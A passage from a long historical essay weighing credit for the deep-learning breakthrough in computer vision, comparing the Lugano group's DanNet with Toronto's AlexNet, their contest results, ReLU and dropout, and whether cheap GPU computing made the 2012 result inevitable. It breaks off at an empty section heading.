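In his 2015 *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, Schmidhuber dated the first official international contests won "with the help of ConvNets" to 2009. He meant three competitions at TRECVID, a yearly evaluation of programs that search and analyse video. DanNet therefore cannot be the first CNN to help win a contest. In later texts, such as *Deep Learning Wins Contest on Mitosis Detection in Breast Cancer Histological Images*, he calls it "the first pure CNN to win contests". By "pure", he seems to mean that the system uses only CNNs for recognition.

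That definition also excludes one of the Lugano group's wins, the online traffic-sign stage of January 2011, because the group's entry relied partly on hand-designed features. This may be why Schmidhuber's list of four wins starts in May, although his March 2012 announcement had counted the January stage as a victory.

Sermanet and LeCun's CNN, which used only raw pixels, had come within an image or two of winning that stage. With slightly different luck, this New York network would have been the first pure CNN to win a stage of a vision contest, four months before Lugano's win with Chinese characters. Lugano's claim is correct, as far as the published results go, but the Lugano group was barely ahead of New York at the start of 2011 and clearly ahead by August.

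The group's unbroken run of wins also depends on which contests it entered. None of the four was an ImageNet contest or required a program to distinguish hundreds of kinds of objects in ordinary photographs.

### The first superhuman result

In *My First Deep Learning System of 1991*, Schmidhuber claimed "the world's first superhuman visual pattern recognition results". In the 2015 critique, he narrowed this to the first such result in a controlled machine learning competition. Even the narrower claim depends on which humans the systems are compared with. The Lugano and New York groups both beat the average test subject in the January stage, but the Lugano group was the first to beat the best individual, in August 2011. Schmidhuber usually cites the August date but uses the average subject for comparison, and by that standard his group shares the first superhuman result with LeCun's.

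### What the AlexNet paper credits to Lugano

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, cite Cireşan's work in four places:

| Topic of the passage | What they cite Lugano for | Lugano paper |
|---|---|---|
| Small datasets | An error below 0.3% on handwritten digits, close to human performance | February 2012 |
| Splitting the network over two GPUs | A "somewhat similar" architecture with columns | February 2011 |
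| Pooling | An example of the usual pooling, in blocks that do not overlap | February 2012 |
| Altering the training images | An example of a common method, next to a paper of 2003 from another group | Both |

Krizhevsky and colleagues in Toronto used the words "somewhat similar" to compare their network's two-card layout with Cireşan's "columnar" CNN, though people often quote the words as if they compared the two networks as a whole. A GTX 580 card had only 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the network the Toronto group wanted, so they put half of the filters on one card and half on another. To save time, they had the cards exchange data only at certain layers. The third convolutional layer read the feature maps on both cards, while the fourth and fifth read only those on their own card. In a diagram the result looks like two columns side by side. Krizhevsky and colleagues qualified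 the comparison with "except that our columns are not independent".

The exception is large, because Lugano's columns are separately trained members of a committee, whereas Toronto's two columns are halves of a single network that were trained together, and neither would work alone. The citation is also odd, because it points to the February 2011 report, but the multi-column design is the subject of the February 2012 paper. Krizhevsky and colleagues may have confused the two.

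The places where the Toronto group does not cite Lugano matter more to Schmidhuber's complaint. Their introduction of CNNs cites seven earlier works, none of them from Lugano. They describe their fast GPU code without mentioning any earlier CNN on a GPU, and they do not mention the contests. Someone who read only their paper would learn from its Lugano citations that Cireşan's group was very good at handwritten digits, but not that it had been winning contests with GPU-trained CNNs since 2011, which Schmidhuber considers the more important achievement.

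In a copy of the anniversary text on the data science site KDnuggets, he acknowledges the citations with the phrase "The similar AlexNet (citing DanNet)". Elsewhere he goes further and describes AlexNet as "building on" DanNet. The citations show that the Toronto group knew the Lugano papers by the time it wrote its own, but not that it took its design or code from them. One of the seven works on CNNs that Krizhevsky and colleagues cite is Krizhevsky's own unpublished 2010 manuscript about convolutional networks on the CIFAR-10 photographs, so he was working on such networks before the Lugano report came out.

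In 2017 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) reprinted *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* with a new prologue and epilogue. Krizhevsky and colleagues now cited Fukushima's CNN and Seppo Linnainmaa's 1970s work on backpropagation. Schmidhuber had accused Hinton and others of neglecting both pioneers, but it is unclear whether his complaints prompted the citations. The passages on Lugano did not change, and the new text does not mention the group.

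### The dispute since 2015

In a 2015 *Nature* review of deep learning, LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Hinton wrote that mainstream computer vision and machine learning researchers had "largely forsaken" CNNs until the 2012 ImageNet contest. Schmidhuber answered that June with his *Critique*, which makes nine complaints, mostly about older work that the review does not credit. He called the remark about CNNs misleading because the traffic-sign contest had been "highly visible", LeCun had co-authored the runner-up, and AlexNet was "very similar" to the 2011 system.

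According to *深度学习大神也撕逼?*, a Chinese-language blog post about the quarrel, LeCun replied that people who make an idea work deserve credit for it, and that reviewers had been rejecting papers on CNNs. The 2017 prologue gives an example from around 2012, when the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks. This supports the review's wording, since Schmidhuber's main counterexample comes from a neural-network conference, where people had never given up on neural networks. His better counterexample is the Lugano paper at CVPR, which shows that computer vision reviewers did not reject every neural-network paper.

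Schmidhuber opened the critique with the principle that whoever invents a method should get credit for inventing it, and whoever popularises it should get credit only for that. This principle works well for Fukushima or Linnainmaa, but less well for DanNet, because by Schmidhuber's own account the Lugano group took known techniques and made them run much faster. If that deserves more than a populariser's credit, it is hard to deny the same to the AlexNet group, which then made the technique work on a million photographs.

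In March 2019 the ACM announced that Bengio, Hinton and LeCun would share the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, for "conceptual and engineering breakthroughs" that had made deep networks a critical part of computing (ACM, *Fathers of the Deep Learning Revolution Receive ACM A.M. Turing Award*, 2019). That wording is broad enough to cover work that was not the first of its kind. The next year Schmidhuber criticised another of Hinton's awards, the Honda Prize. Hinton replied on Reddit in April 2020 that it was unwise to debate credit with Schmidhuber in public, because it would only encourage him. In June 2020 Schmidhuber published a critique of the Turing Award as well. He invited comments from other researchers, a process he calls "massive open online peer review", and announced the expanded version in June 2022 (Schmidhuber, *Scientific Integrity and the History of Deep Learning*).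 DanNet is one of many grievances in these texts.

The 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics went to John Hopfield and Hinton. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credited Hopfield with creating a memory that stores and reconstructs patterns, and Hinton with inventing a method that finds properties in data by itself (*They trained artificial neural networks using physics*, 2024). Schmidhuber called it "a Nobel Prize for plagiarism" in a March 2025 mailing-list reply to the announcement of a panel discussion (Bradford, 2025, *IAIFI Research Panel*). He alleges that the two laureates republished methods that Alexey Ivakhnenko in Ukraine and Shun-Ichi Amari in Japan had developed in the 1960s and 1970s. He did not mention the Lugano network, and his allegation, even if entirely correct, would not affect who achieved what in 2011 and 2012.

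Schmidhuber has continued to write about who deserves credit. His post of 3 August 2025 on who invented CNNs, which the cryptocurrency exchange OKX copied to its site, starts its timeline with Fukushima's work of 1969. His *Who invented deep residual learning?* (September 2025) covers the origins of the method behind what he says is the most cited scientific article of the century. In *Five Months in Munich* (2026), the computer scientist Andreas Maier examined the claims about Schmidhuber's Munich work of 1991, aiming at "Revisiting 1991, Without Erasing the Decades That Made It Scale". The Lugano work of 2011 was part of that scaling, so anyone who wants DanNet to have more credit should agree with Maier that scaling deserves some.

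### What dates can settle

In his mailing-list post, Schmidhuber points out that science has an established way to deal with multiple discovery, based on "time stamps of publications and patents". This works well for the Lugano networks, because the February 2011 report and the published contest results prove that the group won image contests with GPU-trained CNNs before Toronto did. AlexNet was therefore not the first such network. Nobody in the dispute seems to deny that Lugano's wins came earlier.

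We cannot tell from time stamps what made other researchers change their methods. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus made a related point about the Nobel Prize in *Two Nobel Prizes for AI, and Two Paths Forward*. Voltaire "marketed" Newton's discoveries on the Continent without diminishing Newton's priority. But we cannot infer from that priority how many French readers would have accepted Newton's physics without Voltaire.

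Both groups claim to have triggered the change. In *Interview with Jürgen Schmidhuber* (Steiger, 2021), Schmidhuber says, "In 2011, our DanNet triggered the deep convolutional network (CNN) revolution." In the 2017 prologue, Krizhevsky and colleagues write that their network "triggered an overdue paradigm shift in computer vision".

The timing does not show which of the two prompted the shift to deep learning. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), a study of how researchers responded to it, treats 2013 as the first year of the shift. That fits both AlexNet's win in autumn 2012 and Lugano's appearance at CVPR about three months earlier. (Schmidhuber's *Annotated History* puts the win five months after the CVPR paper, but that is when the AlexNet paper was published, in December.) Lugano came first, but that does not show whether the shift would have happened without AlexNet.

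Judging this view requires looking at what researchers in each field responded to. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that computer vision researchers switched to deep networks within a year or two of their win. They have as much of a stake in the matter as Schmidhuber, but they write that the pioneers of CNNs deserve much of the credit and that Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues supplied "the essential missing ingredient", the ImageNet dataset. If that is right, the speed of Lugano's networks was not enough by itself, because no contest the group had entered could have shown how such networks would perform with a million photographs.

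Schmidhuber's evidence for DanNet's influence is weaker. He mentions "tremendous interest from industry" and a reference to the traffic-sign result in the *New York Times*. He also describes work on steel defects for ArcelorMittal, which he dates to 2011 on the anniversary page and to 2010 in the *Annotated History*. None of this shows that computer vision researchers changed their methods because of the work in Lugano. The best evidence comes from Arganda-Carreras and colleagues, who write that the membrane contest may have been a turning point for brain mapping, and in that small field the change may well have started with DanNet.

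## The view that AlexNet was a further step

Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that most computer vision researchers in 2011 assumed a neural network would never learn to classify objects in natural photographs from labelled examples alone. The Lugano wins gave them little reason to change their minds. Traffic signs are designed to be flat, standardised and easy to tell apart, and the 39,209 training photographs for the final showed only about 1,300 physical signs. The ImageNet contest was a good test of the assumption because it supplied 1.2 million training photographs from the web, about 1,000 for each of 1,000 categories.

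Lugano's earlier network for Chinese characters had almost as many training images as AlexNet and more classes. But each image was a grey character on a blank background, 48 by 48 pixels, or 2,304 numbers. AlexNet took in 150,528 numbers per photograph, and the objects varied in pose, lighting and surroundings. On this view, that variety is the main thing AlexNet added.

### The ImageNet contest from 2010 to 2012

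The contest's usual measure was top-5 error, the share of images whose true label is not among a system's five best guesses. This measure suits photographs that contain several objects. If a picture labeled "dog" shows a dog behind some cherries, a system that guesses "cherry" first and "dog" second is still counted as correct.

| Year and place | Team | Method | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, first | NEC-UIUC | Hand-designed features, SVM | 28.2% |
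| 2011, first | XRCE (Xerox) | Fisher vectors | 25.8% |
| 2012, first | Toronto | Seven CNNs | 15.3% |
| 2012, second | ISI (Tokyo) | Several kinds of Fisher vector | 26.2% |

According to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), nobody entered a deep learning system in 2010 or 2011, and AlexNet was the only one in 2012. Fisher vectors were the most refined version of the older approach. To make one, a program computes hand-designed features, such as edge directions, for thousands of small patches of an image, then records how they deviate from a statistical model of typical patches. The Oxford team's 2012 entry produced two lists of about 135,000 numbers per image, one for edge directions and one for colour. The team joined the lists and gave them to a set of SVMs.

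In ImageNet's official results, the best entries from Tokyo, Oxford, a Xerox-INRIA team and Amsterdam had error rates between 26.2% and 29.6%. The Toronto team, which called its entry SuperVision, beat the best of these by almost 11 percentage points. That is nearly 11,000 of the 100,000 test images, so luck cannot explain the lead. Toronto also won the task of locating the object in the picture, with an error rate of 33.5% against Oxford's 50.0%. Toronto did not appear in the results for the third task, telling dog breeds apart.

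The older methods may still have been improving in 2012, even though the table shows that second place that year was slightly worse than first place the year before. The Xerox-INRIA team reported that its new training procedure was about two points better than the previous year's, yet the team scored 27.1%, worse than Xerox's winning 25.8% in 2011. The 2012 data were probably somewhat harder.

### One network or seven

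The 15.3% top-5 error came from averaging the predictions of seven networks. A single AlexNet had an error of 18.2%, and averaging five of them reduced it to 16.4%. For the final entry, the team added two networks with an extra convolutional layer. It had first trained these on a much larger ImageNet release of 15 million images in about 22,000 categories, then retrained them on the contest data. One of these networks alone had an error of 16.6%. This pre-training used labels, unlike the unsupervised pre-training that many researchers had thought necessary.

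A single network therefore accounted for about 8 points of the lead over Tokyo. Averaging five networks added 1.8 points, and including the two trained with extra data added another 1.1. The 16.4% entry, which ImageNet listed separately as "using only supplied training data", is the better figure for comparing methods. Tokyo's entry was also an average of several classifiers, all of the older kind, yet a single CNN beat it. Averaging helped less in Toronto than in Lugano. Using five networks instead of one cut errors by a tenth, whereas Lugano's committees had cut them by a third to a half.

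Krizhevsky and colleagues ran most of their experiments on the 2010 data because the organisers had published the labels of the test images for that year but not for 2012. On the 2010 data, one network had a top-5 error of 17.0%, against 25.7% for the best published method. On a larger set with 10,184 categories, the corresponding figures were 40.9% and 60.9%, so the advantage did not depend on the particular thousand categories in the 2010 data.

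### The two networks compared

Lugano's best-known winner is the traffic-sign network of August 2011, of which the group trained 25 copies.

| | Lugano traffic-sign network | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | About 1.5 million | About 60 million |
| Training images | About 39,000 | About 1.2 million |
| Input | 48 × 48 pixels, colour | 224 × 224 pixels, colour |
| Classes | 43 | 1,000 |
| Convolutional layers | 3 | 5 |
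| Fully connected layers | 2 | 3 |
| Activation function | Scaled tanh | ReLU |
| Dropout | No | In two layers |
| Images per weight update | 1 | 128 |
| GPUs per network | 1 | 2 |
| Training time per network | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 6 days |

AlexNet has 40 times as many weights as Lugano's network, but the convolutional parts are much closer in size. Multiplying out the layers gives about 2.3 million weights in AlexNet's five convolutional layers and up to 0.86 million in Lugano's three. Nearly all the rest of AlexNet's weights are in its fully connected layers. The first of these has 4,096 units, each connected to all 9,216 outputs of the last pooling layer, which makes 37.7 million weights.

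A layer like that can easily memorise the training photographs. The Toronto team, like the one in Lugano, therefore altered the images during training. The program cut a random 224-by-224 patch out of each 256-by-256 photograph, flipped half of the patches left to right, and slightly changed the colours. The processor prepared each batch while the graphics cards were still working on the previous one, so the alterations added no time to the training. Without the random patches, the team would have had to use a much smaller network.

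### ReLU

ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the function f(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Krizhevsky and colleagues took it from a 2010 paper by Vinod Nair and Hinton, though Schmidhuber traces it to Fukushima in 1969.

ReLU's advantage is in the backward pass. Lugano's scaled tanh curve is steep at the centre but flattens on both sides, with a slope of only 0.08 at an input of 3. The error signal can therefore fade on its way back, much as it does with the logistic function. ReLU's slope is 1 for every positive input, so the signal passes through at full strength. For negative inputs the slope is 0, and the unit learns nothing from that image.

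The Toronto team tested the effect on a four-layer CNN for the small CIFAR-10 photographs, choosing the best learning rate for each version. The ReLU network reached a training error of 25% six times faster than the tanh network. The test measured training speed, not accuracy on new images, but speed mattered a great deal to a team with one computer. If the factor of six also held for AlexNet, a training run with tanh would have taken about a month instead of five or six days. According to Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting the network's settings and retraining it. In a year, one machine could complete more than 60 of the shorter runs but only about 11 of the longer ones.

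### Dropout

Dropout switches off each unit in a layer with probability one half every time the network sees a training image. If a unit in the next layer adds up two outputs of 4 and 2, it will receive 6, 4, 2 or 0 with equal probability, for an average of 3. At test time all units stay on and the program halves their outputs, so the sum is again 3. During training no unit can rely on any particular other unit being on, so each has to learn something useful by itself. The effect resembles averaging a huge number of networks that share their weights. Dropout roughly doubles the number of training steps.

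The Toronto group used dropout in AlexNet's two layers of 4,096 units, where the danger of memorising was greatest. Krizhevsky and colleagues write that AlexNet overfits substantially without dropout but give no figure. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, which Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues from the same group published in July 2012, reported a top-1 error (the share of images for which the first guess is wrong) of 42.4% on the 2010 ImageNet data with dropout and 48.6% without it. The best published result was 45.7%, so the group's network beat the older methods only with dropout, though the comparison was not quite clean because the network without dropout also lacked the two big fully connected layers. Within months, AlexNet reduced the error further, to 37.5%.

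### What the other parts contributed

Krizhevsky and colleagues also measured several smaller features, in percentage points of error on ImageNet:

| Feature | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Two cards, with twice as many filters in most convolutional layers | −1.7 | −1.2 |
| Averaging the answers for ten patches of each test image | −1.5 | −1.3 |
| Damping a unit when neighbouring maps are very active at the same spot | −1.4 | −1.2 |
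| Random colour changes in training | more than −1 | not given |
| Pooling blocks that overlap | −0.4 | −0.3 |

Together these come to about 6 points of top-1 error, if they simply add up. AlexNet led the best published method on the 2010 data by 8.2 points, so it would probably still have been slightly ahead without them.

AlexNet's depth also mattered. Removing any one of its middle convolutional layers raised the top-1 error by about 2 points, though each holds only around 1% of the weights. The Lugano group already knew that deeper networks do better, and its CIFAR-10 networks had seven layers with weights, one fewer than AlexNet.

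### Could the Lugano recipe have won in 2012?

The Lugano group's four wins confirm Schmidhuber's view that a network could win vision contests without ReLU or dropout. It is harder to say whether this also holds for ImageNet, because the group did not enter that contest.

CIFAR-10 offers the closest to a direct comparison, since both groups published results on it. Cireşan and colleagues' networks trained on the original images had an average error of 15.9%, and their committee of eight networks had an error of 11.2%. Toronto's four-layer CNN had an error of 13%, or 11% with the damping between neighbouring maps, so one shallow network matched a committee of eight deeper ones. The two groups altered their training images differently, so ReLU may not explain the whole difference, but Toronto's method was clearly better on photographs.

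Later experiments give a rough idea of how AlexNet would have done on ImageNet with tanh. *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet* (Mishkin, Sergievskiy and Matas, 2016) trained a smaller version of AlexNet on ImageNet photographs reduced to 128 pixels, changing one feature at a time. The network's first guess was right for 47.1% of the images with ReLU and 40.1% with tanh, which was hardly better than the 38.9% with no activation function. With the logistic function, the network never began to learn.

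The loss in 2012 could have been larger or smaller than 7 points. Mishkin and colleagues set the starting weights by a newer method that keeps signals at a steady size from layer to layer, which may have helped tanh. But they gave every network the same number of training steps, and a network that learned slowly might have caught up with more. When they added batch normalisation, a 2015 technique that rescales the signals between layers, tanh rose to 44.8% and the logistic function rose to 47.5%, which is slightly above ReLU without batch normalisation. So a network of this kind does not need ReLU, but the best substitute for it did not exist in 2012.

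Dropout was easier to replace. In further runs on the same 128-pixel benchmark, a network without dropout scored 45.6% when its two large layers were reduced from 2,048 units to 1,433. This was 1.5 points below the standard version and about 4 points below the best dropout setting.

Adding both losses to AlexNet's 37.5% top-1 error gives about 46 to 49%, against 45.7% for the best older method. A committee might have recovered about two points. This estimate is crude because it applies losses from small images to large ones, and because Mishkin and colleagues found that the gains from separate improvements add up to slightly more than their combined gain. Still, it suggests that a network of AlexNet's size, built with the Lugano recipe, would have finished close to the Fisher vectors in 2012, perhaps just ahead. Schmidhuber could therefore be right that the recipe was good enough to win.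 But it would almost certainly not have won by 11 points, and a lead of one or two would have looked like an ordinary year's progress.

Lugano would also have needed faster code. AlexNet requires about 720 million multiplications to classify one image, roughly ten times as many as Lugano's network for Chinese characters. That network took 3.4 hours for one pass through its training set. At the same rate of arithmetic, AlexNet's 90 passes through ImageNet would have taken one card about five months. Lugano would have needed less time than that, because its program used a card more efficiently on large networks, but Toronto needed less than a week on two cards. Toronto processed images in batches of 128 rather than one at a time, which must have helped.

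The choice of dataset probably mattered more than any of these techniques. When Mishkin and colleagues cut the training set from 1.2 million images to 200,000, accuracy fell from 47.1% to 30.5%, more than twice the loss from switching to tanh. Even 200,000 is five times the number of traffic-sign photographs. A group that used only small sets of photographs could have built the better network without discovering that it was better.

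### How the field responded

Hsu, a historian at the Computer History Museum in California, writes that DanNet won on smaller collections of images and did not change the direction of computer vision. He considers ImageNet different because it was much larger and more comprehensive. AlexNet's opponents may have mattered as much. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) counts more than fifty participating institutions over the contest's first five years. In 2012 these included some of the leading groups working on hand-designed features, who had tuned their systems for this task. They could not dismiss the benchmark as too easy or too specialised after entering it themselves.

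Even so, when Krizhevsky presented the result in Florence in October 2012, veteran vision researchers "weren't convinced", according to Hsu, though LeCun, who was in the audience, called it a turning point. By 2014, almost all the contest's entrants used GPUs. *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) counts 110 that year, up from 4 in 2012. (The 4 may all be Toronto's, since the team had two entries in each of two tasks.) The winning error fell to 6.7% in 2014 and 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers retired the classification task, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) recounts.

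Krizhevsky and colleagues had more or less predicted this. They wrote in 2012 that their results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets", because making the network bigger had helped every time so far. For a researcher deciding what to work on next, that was perhaps more useful than the win. Lugano's experiments had been less encouraging. On CIFAR-10, going from 300 to 400 maps per layer had brought no further gain, because a bigger network had little more to learn from only 50,000 training images.

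### Code that other researchers could use

The Toronto group also made its method easy to copy. Krizhevsky had written a GPU program for CNNs, cuda-convnet, and trained it on CIFAR-10 before he extended it for ImageNet. He put the code online, and the dropout and AlexNet papers both state that it was publicly available. Other researchers used it for several years. A group that wanted to try a CNN after the 2012 contest could start with a working program instead of writing one from a description.

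The exact version that won was harder to get. Google acquired the code when it bought DNNresearch, the company Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton had founded. Many programs named "AlexNet" on GitHub are reconstructions from the paper. Hsu asked Krizhevsky about the original in 2020, and the museum then negotiated with Google for five years before publishing the 2012 source code in March 2025. By then the code was only of historical interest, and the delay had done little harm because cuda-convnet had been available all along.

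It is unclear whether IDSIA ever released the code for DanNet. Schmidhuber describes the network's influence at length in his anniversary account but mentions no release. He writes there that DanNet's successes "required a precise understanding of the inner workings of GPUs". Few computer vision researchers had that understanding in 2011, so without the code, most of those who believed the Lugano papers could not easily have built a similar network.

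## The view that cheap computing made the breakthrough nearly inevitable

Krizhevsky and colleagues expected AlexNet to improve without any new ideas, once faster cards and bigger datasets came along. Perhaps AlexNet itself had been waiting for the same things. In that case it matters little whether Lugano or Toronto deserves more credit, because somebody else would have done the same work at about the same time. The argument has four steps:

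1. The main ideas in AlexNet were decades old.
2. Too little computing power and too little data had held them back.
3. Both became cheap around 2010.
4. Somebody would therefore have combined them soon afterwards.

Historical evidence can confirm or refute the first three steps. The fourth is a claim about what people would have done, and people may not combine the necessary parts even when those parts are cheap.

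### Karpathy and the network of 1989

Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at the carmaker Tesla, argued in 2022 that computing infrastructure and software had limited progress in deep learning for decades. He wrote that LeCun would have recognised AlexNet's design and training method in 1989. He therefore gave most of the credit for the 2012 breakthrough to the thousands of engineers who had made chips faster and hard drives bigger. Other engineers had built GPUs and CUDA, or the image search and the online marketplace for small jobs that supplied and checked ImageNet's labels. He described the work of Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton as the "final assembly".

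LeCun (2019) makes the milder claim in *Deep Learning Hardware* that the available hardware and software tools have "greatly influenced" progress in neural networks, which leaves room for other influences.

Karpathy also rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network for reading postal codes, an experiment that Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets* (2023) has since turned into course material. The network had only 9,760 weights and learned from 7,291 images of digits, each 16 by 16 pixels. The original images seem to be lost, so Karpathy shrank digits from MNIST to the same size. Training took LeCun's team three days on a Sun workstation and took Karpathy about 90 seconds on a laptop, which is about 3,000 times faster.

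He then kept the network the same size and added later techniques one after another:

| Version | Mistakes on 2,007 test digits |
|---|---|
| LeCun's original | 102 |
| Karpathy's copy | 82 |
| Modern output layer and measure of error | 87 |
| Modern rule for updating the weights | 72 |
| Training images shifted by up to a pixel | 43 |
| Dropout and ReLU | 32 |
| Original method with 50,000 training digits | 54 |
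| All the techniques with 50,000 training digits | 24 |

After that, Karpathy ran out of easy improvements. He concluded that a time traveller to 1989 would soon have needed a bigger network, and therefore a bigger computer, to get any further.

The results are also evidence against the claim that the ideas already existed. The later techniques removed about 60% of the mistakes without a larger network or more data. Training took almost four times as long, but that would have been 12 days on the Sun workstation, which was feasible for LeCun's team. Neither shifting an image by a pixel nor switching off units at random required a graphics card. Yet Hinton's group did not publish the second technique, dropout, until 2012.

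But a researcher in 1989 would have had trouble telling which changes worked. Dropout and ReLU together removed 11 mistakes out of 2,007, a difference that could easily be due to luck. On ImageNet, the same group measured the effect of dropout in whole percentage points, over many thousands of test photographs. Some good ideas are hard to recognise until there is enough computing power to try them on a large scale.

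### Gwern's trap

In *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, a draft for his 2019 newsletter, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen uses this difficulty to explain why the breakthrough came so late and so suddenly. He argues that while computers are slow and datasets small, researchers get better results by building their own knowledge into a program, as vision researchers did with hand-designed features. A neural network has to learn the same things from data, so at first it does worse. Researchers and funders therefore choose other methods, and neural networks are "starved of research", which keeps them looking weak. Falling computing prices make no difference for a long time, because nobody takes the projections seriously.

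Gwern thinks researchers with the right techniques and enough money for supercomputers could have built impressive networks years earlier. But to find those techniques, they would first have had to run many networks that failed, and nobody would have paid for a supercomputer for that.

In his 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern credits the roboticist Hans Moravec with a similar point. Moravec wrote in 1998 that supercomputers powerful enough for AI would exist long before AI researchers could use them, because their owners would reserve them for work such as physics simulations. He thought AI would have to wait for affordable machines, at about $1,000 each. Gwern estimates that the computer that trained AlexNet cost perhaps $1,500, with two graphics cards that had sold for $500 each at launch.

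Gwern calls the unused computing power that builds up in the meantime a hardware overhang. Eventually, in this view, one graphics card is enough to search for the right techniques and to set records, and neural networks are "doomed to success". The Lugano group set its 2010 digit recognition record with less than five days of training on one card, which fits this description well.

Gwern also believes that introducing backpropagation in the 1950s, or convolution in the 1970s, would have made little difference, because no computer at the time could have made much use of either. In a follow-up two years later, *scaling hypothesis revisited*, he finds it painful to reread papers that had the right idea and lacked only the data and computing to make it work.

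Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues began ImageNet in 2007, before any neural network had done well on photographs like the ones it contains. This contradicts one part of Gwern's account, the expectation that researchers will find the right techniques first and then use them to justify creating large datasets.

### How early could the hardware have done it?

If falling computing prices determined when the breakthrough happened, AlexNet should have been barely affordable in 2012 and too expensive a few years earlier. We can check this by counting operations.

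AlexNet needs about 1.43 billion operations to classify one image, counting additions as well as multiplications. Training on an image takes about three times as many, because the backward pass has to calculate both the slopes for the weights and the error signals for the layer below. The Toronto team made 90 passes through 1.2 million images:

1.43 × 10⁹ × 3 × 1.2 × 10⁶ × 90 ≈ 4.6 × 10¹⁷ operations

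A GTX 580 can do at most 1.58 trillion operations a second. At that speed two of them would have finished in about 41 hours. They actually took five to six days, so they ran at about 30% of their peak. If older gaming cards had reached the same share of theirs, one training run would have taken this long:

| Hardware | On sale from | Memory | Peak, in billions of operations a second | One training run |
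|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two GTX 580 cards | November 2010 | 3 GB each | 3,162 | 5 to 6 days |
| One GTX 280 | June 2008 | 1 GB | 622 | About 4 weeks |
| One 8800 GTX | November 2006 | 0.75 GB | 346 | About 7 weeks |

The usual figure for the GTX 280 is 933 billion floating-point operations per second, but that counts an extra multiplication in each clock cycle that programs that add up products can seldom use.

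Even so, 30% is probably too high for the older cards, which lacked the cache of the newer ones. The Lugano program ran two to three times faster on a GTX 480 than on a GTX 285, although the newer card's peak speed is only 1.9 times as high by the same count. The runs in the table could therefore have taken up to 60% longer, or nearly 7 weeks on the 2008 card and 12 on the 2006 card.

Memory would have been a worse problem. For each of AlexNet's 60 million weights, the program stores the weight, its latest gradient and a running record of its recent changes. At four bytes each, these take up 720 million bytes, which would almost have filled the 2006 card before it loaded any images. The outputs and error signals of the network's 650,000 units take up at least another 5 million bytes per image, so the 2008 card would have had room for perhaps 50 or 60 images at a time instead of 128.

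A team could have worked around this limit by spreading the network over several cards, though this would have meant more traffic between them. It could also have halved the width of the fully connected layers to 2,048 units. The whole network would then have had about 27 million weights, and the 2006 card could have held several dozen images as well. The smaller network would have been less accurate, but a single AlexNet beat the 2012 runner-up by 8 percentage points, so it could have lost some accuracy and still won.

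A patient student could therefore have trained something like AlexNet on one card by 2008, and perhaps by 2007. A government could have done it much earlier. The Toronto computer averaged about a trillion operations a second, a speed that the supercomputer ASCI Red reached on a standard benchmark in 1997. The United States used ASCI Red to simulate nuclear weapons, which is the kind of use Moravec had in mind.

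### Why the price does not fix the date

The 8800 GTX cost $600 when it came out. Four years later, the GTX 580 was 4.6 times as fast and cost $500, so speed per dollar had doubled about every 20 months. At that rate, a laboratory willing to spend ten times as much as another can run the same experiment more than five years earlier. Research budgets differ by much more than a factor of ten. The price trend can therefore only show when an experiment becomes affordable on a particular budget, and the budget depends on how promising people think the experiment is.

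Computing that seemed cheap in 1989 was still far too slow to train AlexNet. Popular Science's *From the archives* quotes a 1989 article in which Naomi Freundlich credited a revival of neural networks largely to cheap memory, more computing power and better learning rules. All three had improved, but LeCun's training run that year took only about 64 billion operations, and training AlexNet at the speed of his workstation would have taken about 59,000 years. The breakthrough came more than two decades later, so the falling prices of 1989 were not a sign that it was close.

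The amount of computing needed also depends on the method. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found in 2020 that the computing needed to match a given ImageNet result had halved every 16 months since 2012, according to the title of their article in Gwern's *'experience curve' directory*. That is a reduction by a factor of about 38 over seven years. With the methods of 2019, AlexNet's accuracy would in principle have taken a day or two of computing on the card of 2006, so people in 2006 were held back partly because they did not know the later techniques.

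### What the failed runs would have cost

Gwern argues that a calculation of this kind gives only the cost of the successful run for someone who already knows the recipe, and leaves out all the runs people needed to find it.

According to Hsu, Krizhevsky spent a year adjusting the network. If his two cards were busy for that whole year, the same computing would have taken about five years on one GTX 280 and about nine on one 8800 GTX. Because the older cards were less efficient, it might have taken eight and fifteen years, respectively.

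That rules out a student with one card, but a laboratory could have bought more cards. Nine to fifteen 8800 GTXs could have done as much computing in a year as Krizhevsky did. The cards would have cost $5,500 to $9,000, plus the computers to hold them, which was not an extraordinary sum for a research group in 2007.

Extra cards would have let a researcher try many variations side by side, but with one 8800 GTX per run, the results would have taken seven weeks or more. The researcher could have used them to decide what to try next only about seven times a year, whereas Krizhevsky could see how a change had worked within a week. A team could have stopped hopeless runs early or experimented on smaller images, as the Toronto group did when it compared ReLU with tanh on CIFAR-10. Those tests needed far less computing than AlexNet itself.

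Most of the cost of producing AlexNet lay in earlier research, which is harder to estimate. Krizhevsky could build on his own earlier CNN program, on ReLU and on dropout, which came out of years of experiments with mostly mediocre results. A laboratory trying to produce AlexNet in 2007 would have had to fund much of that work itself, without knowing whether it would lead anywhere.

I think Gwern is right that this makes 2007 an unlikely date, even though the cards were fast enough. But his answer also weakens the link between the price of computing and the date of the breakthrough. By 2007 the search would have cost about as much as many ordinary research projects, so researchers held back mainly because they did not expect it to succeed. Cheaper cards reduced the amount that a researcher who did expect success had to spend, but they would not have helped if nobody had expected it.

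### The earliest possible date and the latest likely one

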